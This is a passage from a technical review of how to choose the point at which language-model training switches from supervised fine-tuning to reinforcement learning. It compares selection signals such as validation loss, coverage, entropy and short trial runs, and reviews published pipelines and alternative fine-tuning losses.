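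When Kang and colleagues trained for more epochs on the same data, validation loss eventually rose sharply. Models with a higher loss then gained less from RL, even though their pass@1 had kept rising during SFT. Kopiczko and colleagues showed that accuracy can improve while loss rises, but Kang and colleagues' result suggests that a rising loss can still mean a smaller gain from RL. They recommend using the two measurements together and discarding any model that has both a lower pass@1 and a higher loss than another.

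They reject validation loss for comparing models trained on different datasets. In their experiments, each dataset had its own validation examples, and some kinds of solution are easier to predict. A model trained and tested on short, formulaic solutions can have a low loss without being better at mathematics.

Ding and colleagues appear to contradict this. Across their datasets, the lowest validation loss in each SFT run had a correlation of −0.90 with the highest fitted ceiling after RL. For Llama3.2-3B, where they used observed scores instead of fitted ones, the correlation was −0.98:

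| SFT examples | Lowest validation loss | Best score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 25 |
| 102,000 easy | 0.59 | 54 |
| 102,000 mixed | 0.54 | 55 |
| 102,000 hard | 0.50 | 56 |
| 889,000 | 0.40 | 70 |

The two findings are compatible, because Ding and colleagues measured every model on the same 199 solutions, while Kang and colleagues say they lacked a common, representative validation set. Ding and colleagues could easily assemble a common set because all the training solutions came from DeepSeek's models. If the datasets had different authors, a validation set written by one of them would favour the model trained on that author's style.

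The correlation is also less useful than its strength suggests, because the smallest and largest datasets account for most of it, and a developer could have ranked those two by counting examples. The three datasets of equal size are a better test. Their losses predict the right order, but their final scores are only about two points apart.

The correlation also doesn't show when to stop within a run, because it compares the best point of one run with the best point of another. The evidence for stopping near the minimum comes from the comparison of phases, which favoured the stable phase on large datasets and was much less clear on small ones. A loss measured on the training task can also miss damage elsewhere. In the card game used by Jin and colleagues, accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then fell while the loss was still improving.

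### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain mathematically why an average loss can mislead. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the training data writes solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the trained model does. They define the coverage profile as

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

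with $y$ drawn from the source. It is the share of the source's solutions that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the source does, so lower is better. They prove that this share determines, up to constant factors, how well a model does when it may sample about $N$ answers and keep the best. Their theory is mainly about pre-training, though the setup also includes SFT. They say that the link to GRPO is less well understood.

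The loss depends on the average logarithm of the same ratio, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose model A makes every solution 20 times less likely than the source does, a divergence of 3 nats. Model B matches the source on 90% of solutions but makes the other 10% about 485 million times less likely, a divergence of 2 nats. B has the lower loss. But in 64 attempts, A can still produce any solution that the source produces readily, while B has almost no chance of producing a tenth of them. At $N = 64$, the coverage profile is 0 for A and 0.1 for B.

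A low divergence guarantees some coverage, because $\text{Cov}_N$ is at most the divergence divided by $\log(N/e)$. But the guarantee is weak. For model B, it only caps the uncovered share at 63%, and it gets weaker as solutions get longer, since the divergence adds up over tokens.

In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, divergence fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted the chance of success in $N$ attempts better than divergence did.

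Nobody knows the source's true probabilities, so developers can't compute coverage directly. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between a small number of checkpoints, which picked better checkpoints in the graph task than choosing by lowest divergence did. A simple version could compare each pair of checkpoints by counting, for each one, the held-out solutions to which it gives at most 1/64 of the probability the other gives. If an early checkpoint falls short by this much on 12 of 200 solutions and a late one on 30, the early checkpoint wins, even if its average loss is higher. The count uses the same model outputs as the validation loss, so it takes almost no extra computation.

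This method is less reliable for long solutions because small differences per token add up. Over 500 tokens, an average difference of 0.008 nats per token makes one checkpoint's probability about 55 times the other's. Most of that difference may come from wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. Pass@k avoids this problem by accepting any correct answer, but it requires sampling answers from each checkpoint.

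### Entropy before reinforcement learning

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to measure variety before RL. It proves that in a simplified setting, where a policy chooses one answer from a fixed list, GRPO without a drift penalty inevitably reduces variety. With the penalty, the final policy can't be more varied than the initial one. A language model is more complicated because its answers share weights, so reinforcing one answer can make another more likely.

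Aphale and Liu screen checkpoints using average first-token entropy, which needs no sampling, and flag any checkpoint below 0.18 nats as high risk. During RL, they also compare the lowest entropy among five problems at steps 10 and 150, and flag the run if it has fallen by more than half. Stopping a flagged run at step 150 instead of step 400 saves 62.5% of the steps.

In the seed that they used to set the thresholds, the two checks gave these results:

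| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Fall from step 10 to step 150 | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | Neither |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | Screen |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | Both |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | Neither |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | Both |

Both checks flag the worst checkpoint, but the 3.8-epoch checkpoint passes both, and its peak pass@10 in this seed was only 0.585. The flagged checkpoints at 1.9 and 2.9 epochs reached 0.765 and 0.636, and Aphale and Liu's larger evaluation ranks the 1.9-epoch checkpoint best after RL.

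In their slides, Aphale and Liu say that the diagnostic selects the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, raising pass@10 from 0.553 to 0.643. In the paper, however, they treat 5.8 epochs as too risky and then take the checkpoint that did best after RL, which a developer can't do before running RL. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest entropy would have meant stopping at 1.0 epochs, with a pass@10 of 0.597 and about half the gain claimed in the slides.

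Across all 15 Qwen runs, entropy before RL had a correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10. But anything that changes steadily during SFT would also correlate with the peak here, because the number of epochs alone puts the five average peaks in perfect order. Aphale and Liu claim only that lower entropy means more risk, not that the 0.18 threshold applies to other models.

DeepSeek-Coder casts some doubt even on that. Its 5.8-epoch checkpoint did well after RL, although it was only just above the threshold on average and the reported spread across three seeds implies that at least one was below it. Conversely, the label-smoothed checkpoint had the highest entropy of all and the worst result.

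A single entropy measurement before RL may also be a poor predictor of entropy later in training. *DeReason* (2026) compared RL from a base model with RL from a fine-tuned version of it. Entropy started at about 2.0 nats for the base model and 0.30 for the fine-tuned one. The base model's entropy dropped steeply within 20 steps and later settled below 0.10, lower than the fine-tuned model's. A rule that always prefers higher entropy would also have chosen the base model, which means skipping SFT entirely.

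### Stopping at peak diversity

*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (Xinran Li et al., ICLR 2026) uses diversity, measured by entropy and self-BLEU, to find a turning point within one SFT run. It reports that checkpoints with peak diversity consistently gave better results after RL than checkpoints with the highest score.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference text. For self-BLEU, a developer samples several answers to the same problem, scores each one against the others, and averages the scores. A high value means the answers are alike. The calculation is trivial and can reuse the answers sampled for pass@k.

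Unlike first-token entropy, self-BLEU covers whole answers, so it can detect whether answers that open the same way diverge later. But it compares wording rather than reasoning. "Let x be the number" and "Let n be the number" share four of their five words but only two of their four word pairs, although the mathematics is identical. Two solutions can also share nearly all their wording and differ in the one step that makes them right or wrong. Nonsense lowers self-BLEU just as a new method does, so self-BLEU needs to be read alongside a measure of success.

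Xinran Li and colleagues call the underlying problem distributional forgetting, meaning drift away from the base model. In their account, a loss of diversity is a warning sign of this drift, but diversity may not itself be what RL needs.

Their second proposal, Adaptive Early-Stop Loss (AESL), changes SFT so that the exact stopping point matters less. With one checkpoint, training stops for every token at the same time, although the model learned some tokens long before others. AESL gives each token its own weight. According to Machine Heart's *SFT Scores Don’t Predict RL Potential*, this weight falls as the model becomes more confident of the token. Another weight depends on the model's average confidence in the text so far, so the loss on the rest of a solution is relaxed if the model already reproduces the start well.

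If the token weight were $1-p$, for example, the push on a token with probability 0.9 would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, while the push on a token with probability 0.2 would fall only from 0.8 to 0.64. Training would then concentrate on tokens the model hasn't learned yet and largely leave alone those where standard SFT would eliminate the remaining alternatives.

The AESL experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. After RL, models trained with AESL scored higher on average than models trained with standard SFT, models given no SFT, and models whose SFT stopped at peak diversity. These results support gentler SFT, but they don't show that diversity is the reason, because AESL also keeps the model closer to the base model.

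### Short trial runs

The most direct test is to start RL from several checkpoints, stop early and compare the results. These short runs can reveal problems that no measurement before RL would show, such as the early collapse of the label-smoothed checkpoint. They also test the RL software and settings that the developer will use.

Aphale and Liu report that the reversed order of the Qwen checkpoints was already visible at step 50. Running RL for 50 steps from each of the five checkpoints would take 250 steps, or 62.5% of one full run. Their entropy readings suggest that even shorter trials might be enough. Entropy at step 10 had a correlation of +0.82 with peak pass@10, stronger than the correlation for entropy before RL or for the fall in entropy by step 150 (−0.69). The improvement over the pre-RL reading may come from how they measured entropy, since they used the lowest value among five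 problems during RL and the average of 40 before it. If so, a developer could get the same improvement by using the lowest value before RL, without running any RL steps.

Kang and colleagues are sceptical of short trials because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest. Starting scores can mislead too: the one-epoch model in *GUI Exploration Lab* started lowest and finished highest. A short trial is therefore more useful for detecting checkpoints that collapse than for ranking the rest.

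Kang and colleagues suggest taking a few candidates through to the end of RL and using their final scores to calibrate a measurement that takes less compute. A line fitted to the pass@64 and final scores of three Llama models, which differed in their amount of SFT, explained 80% of the variation in final scores among the other 13, compared with 48% for pass@1. This is worthwhile only for a team with many candidates.

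### A selection worked through

Aphale and Liu published enough figures to try several rules on the same checkpoints. These are the Qwen averages before RL:

| SFT epochs | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@64 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.932 | 0.227 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.901 | 0.163 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.907 | 0.156 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.171 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.897 | 0.120 |

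The next table shows which checkpoint each rule picks for Qwen and for DeepSeek-Coder, and that checkpoint's pass@10 after RL in the larger evaluation. Aphale and Liu report no pass@64 for the DeepSeek-Coder checkpoints that went through RL.

| Rule | Qwen pick | Qwen after RL | DeepSeek pick | DeepSeek after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pass@1 | 5.8 | 0.553 | 3.8 or 5.8 (tie) | 0.870 or 0.875 |
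| Highest pass@10 | 5.8 | 0.553 | 1.9 | 0.884 |
| Highest pass@64 | 1.0 | 0.597 | – | – |
| Highest entropy | 1.0 | 0.597 | 1.0 | 0.841 |
| Highest pass@1 above 0.18 nats | 1.0 | 0.597 | 3.8 or 5.8 (tie) | 0.870 or 0.875 |
| Best in hindsight | 1.9 | 0.643 | 1.9 | 0.884 |

No rule finds the best Qwen checkpoint. Pass@64 does as well as entropy despite being nearly flat, but the checkpoint it picks leads by only about one problem in 40. Entropy alone picks the worst DeepSeek-Coder checkpoint because it doesn't measure how much the model can already do. Using entropy only to exclude risky checkpoints, and pass@1 to choose among the rest, avoids the worst choice for both models. But the entropy threshold came from the Qwen runs, so they can't independently test it. The threshold is also fragile. In the single seed above, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint also clears the 0.18-nat threshold, so the rule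 picks it if its pass@1 is higher than the 1.0-epoch checkpoint's, as it is on average.

For Qwen, selecting by pass@1 and selecting by pass@64 give checkpoints at opposite ends of the fine-tuning run, which is a good reason to try a short RL run from both. Fifty steps from each would take a quarter of the compute of a full run. In the seed that Aphale and Liu describe in detail, pass@10 after 50 steps was 0.748 for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint and 0.527 for the 5.8-epoch one. For DeepSeek-Coder, a trial would probably have shown no clear winner, but the best and worst choices differ by only 0.043.

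## How published training pipelines set the boundary

Developers had to decide when to switch from imitation to reward long before reasoning models existed. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) introduced MIXER, which makes the switch gradually. The network first imitates whole example texts for a set number of epochs. It then keeps imitating the beginning of each text but learns the last few words with REINFORCE, an early RL algorithm. The portion learned by RL grows in steps. In a 20-word text with five-word steps, RL covers the last 5 words, then the last 10, then the last 15, and finally all 20.

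A gradual switch leaves more to decide than a sudden one, because the developer has to set the number of imitation epochs, the number of epochs per step and the size of the steps. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to this schedule and to other settings, such as the learning rate.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI faced the same choice with InstructGPT. Its SFT models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but more epochs kept improving both people's ratings of the answers and the scores from a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers. OpenAI therefore chose its final SFT model by reward-model score. However, it used that model mainly as a baseline. According to the paper's appendix, RL started from a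 separate model with only two epochs of SFT, so the results are weaker support for a late switch than they seem.

### What large developers disclose

Several well-known pipelines from 2025 deliberately kept SFT light before RL. DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-R1 a "cold start", a short SFT stage with only thousands of examples. Alibaba wanted to teach its Qwen3 models basic patterns of reasoning without limiting what RL could add, so it preferred to keep SFT examples and training steps to a minimum. Meta warned in its account of Llama 4, which Kang and colleagues cite, that too much SFT can restrict exploration during RL. Meta removed the examples that its own models had rated as easy, which made up more than half of its SFT data.

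NVIDIA used far more SFT for the mathematics and programming model in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), with millions of example solutions. With two versions of the dataset, one containing nearly twice as many solutions per problem, accuracy on AIME 2024 and a programming benchmark rose until about the fifth epoch and then levelled off. NVIDIA suggests that some overfitting helps with long solutions because of exposure bias, which arises because the model has to continue its own text in use, including any mistakes, but never does so in SFT. NVIDIA measured this accuracy after SFT alone, so the plateau shows when more SFT stops helping, which may not be the best time to start RL.

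*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is more recent but gives no rule for setting the boundary. It describes an initial fine-tuning phase followed by GRPO, with RL settings close to those of DeepSeek's earlier models. It does not report the number of SFT examples, the number of epochs or how DeepSeek chose a checkpoint, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek still keeps the fine-tuning stage small.

Even a published number of SFT examples can be misleading. In *Q&A 3*, a set of course slides on post-training, Lambert says that SFT is now in some ways almost indistinguishable from mid-training, a late phase of pre-training on selected data. Both give the model its first reasoning behaviours. A pipeline with a small SFT stage may therefore have done much of its imitation training during mid-training. Lambert adds that larger models mostly need less SFT data, so an amount that suits a small model may be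 too much for a large one.

### Small fixed budgets

Smaller projects often publish the numbers. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model that turns business problems into optimisation programs, and *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) describes agents that craft items in Minecraft. The model in *HaPRL* (2026) answers questions by inspecting parts of an image. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026), Gong, Gu and colleagues trained a model to predict the next decision in a research project. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compares on-policy distillation with RL as ways of continuing after SFT.

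| Pipeline | SFT examples | Length of SFT | How developers chose the starting point for RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | 1,410 | 25 updates | Fixed length |
| *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* | 4,791 | 2 epochs | Fixed length |
| Verma | A few hundred | 313 updates | Loss and token accuracy levelled off |
| Gong and colleagues | 375 | 5 epochs | Highest score |
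| *HaPRL* | 6,057 | 5 epochs | Best behaviour on 20 prompts |
| *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* | About 384,000 | 1 epoch | Highest score among four learning rates |

Developers who fix a small SFT budget in advance mostly want the model to produce attempts that a program can grade. *ReasonSTL* (2026) describes a model that translates ordinary language into a formal language for signals that change over time. Its developers ran one epoch of SFT to make valid JSON and valid tool calls more likely in early rollouts, then nine epochs of RL. The developers of the Minecraft agents likewise wanted SFT to teach input and output formats and basic skills. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), on research agents, reports 2.5 epochs of SFT followed by 80 steps of GRPO.

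Some of these budgets follow convention. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of small research models, calls about three epochs the common choice and cites its own results as support. It tested 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 epochs on 100,000 examples. Scores on the trained task levelled off at around eight epochs, and RL added less to models with more SFT. These results support stopping well before 32 epochs, but they don't show that three is the best number, because the study didn't test it.

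Other studies set the SFT budget to keep an experimental comparison fair. The Minecraft study compares one agent that does everything with a group of three specialists. The single agent trained on all 4,791 examples, while each specialist trained only on those for its own role, so both arrangements used the same total compute for SFT. However, with two epochs and 16 examples per update, the single agent received about 600 updates and the specialist with the fewest examples about 90, so the agents may not have been equally ready for RL.

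The number of updates is also hard to interpret without the learning rate. The 25 updates in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* used a peak learning rate of $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$, one-sixteenth of the rate in *ReasonSTL*. The rate then decayed on a schedule set to end at update 25, so the developers had to choose the stopping point before training began. They give no reason for choosing 25 updates, which is slightly more than one pass through the 1,410 examples.

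They chose the SFT examples to make useful attempts more likely during RL. They first sampled several solutions per problem from the base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to see how often it succeeded. About 58% of the SFT examples came from problems that the model solved at most a fifth of the time, including 405 that it had never solved. The table gives the results on 93 hard test problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
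|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% | 46.2% |
| SFT only | 18.8% | 33.3% |
| RL only | 33.9% | 44.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 35.9% | 51.6% |

SFT lowered the model's pass@1 and pass@8, yet RL after SFT gave the best final result. Anyone choosing by either score would have skipped SFT. The developers think SFT disturbed the model's usual outputs and narrowed its sampling, but also taught it ways of formulating problems that RL could then strengthen.

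The evidence that SFT helped is limited, though. SFT followed by RL solved seven more problems than RL alone at pass@8, but the two runs followed different training schedules. On a separate validation set, RL alone scored 48.0% after 200 updates, and SFT followed by the same number of RL updates scored 46.6%. That gap is too small to favour either, because four runs from identical base weights had scored between 33.9% and 40.1% before any training.

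### Choosing the highest score

Kang and colleagues attribute the best-score rule partly to separate teams handling SFT and RL. The SFT team doesn't learn how good a starting point it has supplied until the RL team has finished. Tuning both stages together would solve this, but repeated RL runs require too much compute.

The same division affects the number of epochs. According to Kang and colleagues, teams with few good examples tend to repeat them until the score stops improving, while teams with more examples than they can process tend to make a single pass. In their experiments, both habits were usually worse than a few passes over a moderate amount of data. They also name *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* among the works that assume a model that is stronger after SFT will stay stronger after RL.

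Separate teams cannot fully explain the rule, because small research groups that run both stages themselves also use it. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* trained models at four learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, for about 3,000 updates each. It then tested them on competition mathematics and started both RL and distillation from the model that scored best. This is a reasonable way to avoid a badly tuned model, but it doesn't show whether another learning rate would have given RL a better start.

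Gong and colleagues chose among SFT epochs using a judge model, which scored each predicted research decision from 0 to 4 by how closely it matched what the researchers had done. The score peaked at the third epoch, after about 70 updates, while test loss was still falling at the fifth. Choosing by loss would have meant more SFT here, but less for InstructGPT. RL used the same judge and scale for its reward, so the SFT score measured what RL would optimise. The average score was 1.03 before training, 1.20 after SFT and 1.51 after RL. Gong and colleagues don't report RL from the other epochs, so the third may not have been the best starting point.

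A score can also measure behaviour instead of accuracy. *HaPRL* reports that checkpoints with a lower loss often got stuck inspecting the same part of an image repeatedly. It therefore compares checkpoints on 20 held-out prompts by how often they give an answer, how often they point to a valid part of the image, how often they run too long, and how long their answers are. This test catches faults that the loss misses and that make rollouts useless for RL. But each prompt changes a rate by five percentage points, so the test is more reliable for rejecting a broken checkpoint than for ranking two sound ones.

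In *iCoder-27B* (2026), an AI agent led the development of a programming model. Its instructions fixed the quality checks for the data but left the amount of SFT and the stopping point to be decided by experiment. The goal was a minimal cold start on tasks that the base model had never solved. Results on a fixed evaluation then determined which checkpoint to use and whether the agent should go back for more data or move on to the next stage.

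### Loss plateaus, diversity and trial runs

Verma's rule is to start RL when the SFT loss flattens and token accuracy stops rising. In the 313-update run, token accuracy, the share of next tokens in the examples that the model predicts correctly, rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. Verma argues that by then the model has learned the form of a good answer, which is all that SFT has to teach it before RL. A smooth run also shows that the data and the training software work before the more expensive stage begins.

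Both measurements give the model the example's earlier tokens, so Verma also checks text that the model writes by itself. The answers should be in a readable format, and at least some should be correct. This check protects against starting reinforcement learning too soon, but the rule has no check for attempts that have become too alike.

Ding and colleagues recommend switching to RL at a similar plateau, measured on validation loss, and they base this on RL runs from many checkpoints. Developers who rely on summaries may get the opposite advice, because the survey by Yu and colleagues cites the same paper as evidence that early checkpoints are better starting points.

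Few developers say that they chose a checkpoint for its diversity, as the developer of *SignalReasoner* did.

Choosing by trial RL runs is also rare. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* came closest, by running RL from three checkpoints and keeping the one that stayed stable. Verma adopted a smaller test after an RL run earned no reward in 156 steps. Before each new run, Verma samples some groups to confirm that rewards differ within them and decides in advance when to give up. If the first steps produce no successes and no mixed groups, Verma stops the run and changes the task. The test takes little compute, but it can miss a checkpoint that starts well and collapses later.

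### Pipelines with more than one boundary

Many pipelines alternate between SFT and RL. DeepSeek-R1 went through a small SFT stage, RL, a second SFT stage and a final round of RL. The second SFT stage started again from the base model and used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning solutions sampled from the model trained up to that point. The first switch from SFT to RL therefore affected the final model only through the examples it helped produce, while the second set the starting weights for the final round of RL.

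Lambert writes that industrial post-training has a surprising number of stages, and that developers split models into separate versions and later merge them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, for instance, follows SFT with RL on one subject area after another. Each RL stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so a loss of variety in one stage can limit the next, even if SFT ended at the right time.

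*SLAI T-Rex-V2* shows how a change of answer format at such a boundary can make a checkpoint look worse than it is. After the 25 SFT updates, the developers ran 200 RL updates on direct answers and then up to 200 on answers with long reasoning. When they switched to the reasoning format, the validation score fell from 46.6% to 33.1%, although the weights had not changed. Over a quarter of the answers never closed their reasoning section, and all of these hit the length limit. After 20 more updates, the score was back up to 44.9%.

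The same developers do give a rule for ending RL. In the second RL stage, the validation score reached the same peak at updates 120 and 160 and had fallen by update 200. The developers chose update 160 because it had the higher average reward and produced fewer programs that were too large to solve.

Lambert says that a newer arrangement is emerging, in which developers train several specialist models in parallel and then combine them by on-policy distillation. DeepSeek-V4 follows this pattern. DeepSeek gave each specialist its own SFT and RL, then used more than ten of them to teach one student. This replaced the stage in which its previous model had trained on all subjects together by RL. The student writes its own answers, and training lowers

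$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. At each token, the student compares its probabilities for the whole vocabulary with those of the specialist for the subject. Unlike in GRPO, it therefore learns something even when all its attempts at a problem fail.

The DeepSeek-V4 pipeline switches each specialist from SFT to RL, then moves from RL to distillation, and DeepSeek gives no stopping rule for any of these switches. The distillation formula suggests that narrowing in a specialist would carry over to the student, because it penalises the student for giving probability to alternatives the specialist has almost ruled out, just as a drift penalty does in RL. This matters less here than it would if more RL followed, because distillation produces the final model and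 no later stage depends on its exploration.

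## Methods that make the stopping point matter less

Several groups have tried to make the choice of checkpoint less critical. Some change SFT so that it narrows the model less. Others mix SFT with RL, so there is no single point at which to switch, or adjust RL so that it works better from a poor starting checkpoint.

### A stopping rule for every token

Li and colleagues, whose analysis of logits showed why standard SFT never stops by itself, propose a replacement loss called GEM. In its simplest form, each update takes probability only from the token that is currently most likely, and the updates stop once the example's token is the most likely, so the alternatives keep their remaining probability.

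In the earlier four-token example, GEM stops after two updates, when the target token's probability has reached 0.41 and the entropy is still 1.28 nats. Ten updates of standard SFT cut the entropy to 0.36 nats.

The version for real networks is smoother. Standard SFT lowers the logit of each competing token $j$ in proportion to its probability $p_j$. GEM uses a sharpened probability instead:

$$q_j = \frac{p_j^{1/\beta}}{\sum_v p_v^{1/\beta}}$$

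At $\beta = 1$, GEM is standard SFT, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the stopping rule. Suppose the example's token has reached a probability of 0.9 and one alternative has the remaining 0.1. Standard SFT pushes the alternative down with a weight of 0.1, while GEM at $\beta = 0.5$ uses a weight of 0.012. GEM's push therefore fades early, much as it does with the adaptive early-stop loss.

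Li and colleagues drew many answers from fine-tuned models and found that those trained with GEM often needed only half as many samples as those trained with standard SFT to reach the same performance. Wang and colleagues compared GEM with their own method after RL.

### Keeping variety where the model is unsure

In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang and colleagues found that an entropy bonus on every token added mostly noise. Their alternative, CurioSFT, raises entropy mainly where the model is already undecided. A slowly updated copy of the model acts as a teacher. At each position, the method raises the teacher's temperature, which spreads its probabilities more evenly without changing their order. The student minimises

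$$L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}\right)^2$$

so it learns the example but pays a penalty for becoming much more confident than the teacher. The method chooses each temperature to add a set amount of entropy, $0.5\,\sigma(2(H-1.2))$ nats, where $H$ is the teacher's entropy at that position and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A position with 2 nats of entropy gains 0.42. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is only 0.07, and the teacher's probabilities become about 0.86 and 0.14.

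Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on 46,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then ran 500 steps of GRPO. PSFT limits how far the policy can move during SFT, and DFT re-weights each token by the probability the model gives it. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT method | Entropy after SFT | Score before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.31 | 48.5 | 53.7 |
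| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 58.7 |

After RL, CurioSFT scored 5 points higher than standard SFT, and half of that lead existed before RL. On two other models, the lead after RL was 2.3 points (Qwen3-4B) and 2.0 points (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Each training step took about 25% longer with CurioSFT.

Preserved entropy can't explain all of these gains. PSFT left the model with almost the same entropy as standard SFT, yet it finished 3 points higher and slightly ahead of GEM, which had twice the entropy.

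### Weakening the pull of unlikely tokens

PSFT's result suggests that large changes to the model may cause some of the harm. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (2026) traces the loss of earlier abilities mainly to tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. These tokens produce the largest gradients, because the gradient on the training token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The paper therefore clips the update for each token.

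A clip affects mostly unlikely tokens. If each round of training can raise a token's probability by at most 20%, a token at 0.001 can reach only 0.0012 in one round and needs about 34 rounds to reach 0.5. A token at 0.9 never meets the limit, because a 20% rise would take it past 1. The paper reports that clipping reduced forgetting on unfamiliar tasks by 11.54% and improved performance after RL by 7.09% on tests of agents.

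GIFT, the finite-temperature method of Zhao and colleagues, works similarly in practice. At the weights $\beta$ they put on the example's token, the softened target is close to the standard one except for tokens to which the base model assigns extremely low probability.

Two base models were fine-tuned for six epochs on 10,000 mathematics solutions, then trained with GRPO on 10,000 other problems. The table shows average scores on four mathematics and two programming benchmarks after RL.

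| SFT method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| DFT | 50.9 | 31.3 |
| PSFT | 56.3 | 35.5 |
| GIFT | 59.6 | 39.1 |

Standard SFT without any RL scored 55.2 and 34.0, so RL added almost nothing to it on average. The standard checkpoints were therefore poor starting points, which makes the experiment a useful test. GIFT's lead is less certain than it looks, because half of its gain on Qwen came from two AIME tests with only 30 problems each. Zhao and colleagues also chose $\beta$ for each model in a pilot that compared mathematics scores after RL, which may have favoured GIFT.

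Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens can go too far, because they can include the format or method that SFT is supposed to teach. DFT gives them very little weight, and it finished 3 to 4 points below standard SFT here, although it was slightly ahead in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. PSFT's effect varied between models. On four general tests after RL, it raised Qwen's average from 59.8 to 63.7 but lowered Llama's from 47.0 to 33.4.

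### Adding useful habits to the examples

In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) change the examples instead of the loss. They first derive how much one GRPO update on a problem improves the model on other problems. If a share $\alpha$ of the rollouts is correct, the improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, which is zero when the rollouts are all correct or all wrong. It also depends on whether the gradients from those rollouts point in a direction that helps on the other problems.

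Their method, BRIDGE, is meant to improve both factors. It turns each worked solution into a graph that shows which quantities depend on which others, and then inserts three kinds of passage:

- The solver starts on a quantity too early, notices that the inputs aren't known yet, and goes back.
- The solver gathers the relevant facts before working out a quantity.
- The solver splits a complicated calculation into smaller ones.

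The last kind appears in every step, and each of the others has a 10% chance of appearing. Cen and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated word problems and arithmetic puzzles. The table gives accuracy before and after the same GRPO training.

| Task and model | Standard examples | With added behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.2 → 46.2 | 44.8 → 91.4 |
| Word problems, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0 → 57.2 | 59.2 → 89.6 |
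| Word problems, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.6 → 31.0 | 40.4 → 64.6 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6 → 37.8 | 2.2 → 55.2 |
| Puzzles, Llama-3.2-1B | 12.6 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 47.6 |

These gains are much larger than those from any change to the loss. On the puzzles, a developer who picked the model with the higher SFT score would have rejected the better starting point both times.

More varied examples did not have the same effect. When Cen and colleagues quadrupled the number of examples by giving solutions to the same word problems with the steps in different orders, the scores after RL were 46.2, 60.6 and 33.6, at most 3.4 points higher than with standard examples. Of the three kinds of added behaviour, only the passages about turning back raised entropy. The other two made the example solutions easier for the model to predict, yet each of the three by itself increased the gain from RL for the smaller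 Qwen model. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' earlier finding that RL works better on models that already have useful reasoning habits.

The setting was favourable, however, because the puzzles come with a clear graph of what depends on what, which ordinary mathematics proofs and programming tasks lack. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

It is uncertain whether any of these changes to SFT makes the stopping point matter less. Wang and colleagues compared their methods after three epochs, Zhao and colleagues after six, and Cen and colleagues after two or five, depending on the task. Each team therefore showed a better result at one length of SFT. To show that the length matters less, they would have to run RL from an early and a late checkpoint with both the old and the new method, and find a smaller gap between the two results with the new one.

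### Mixing imitation into reinforcement learning

Another option is to remove the boundary and train the model on example solutions during reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues describe and test three such methods.

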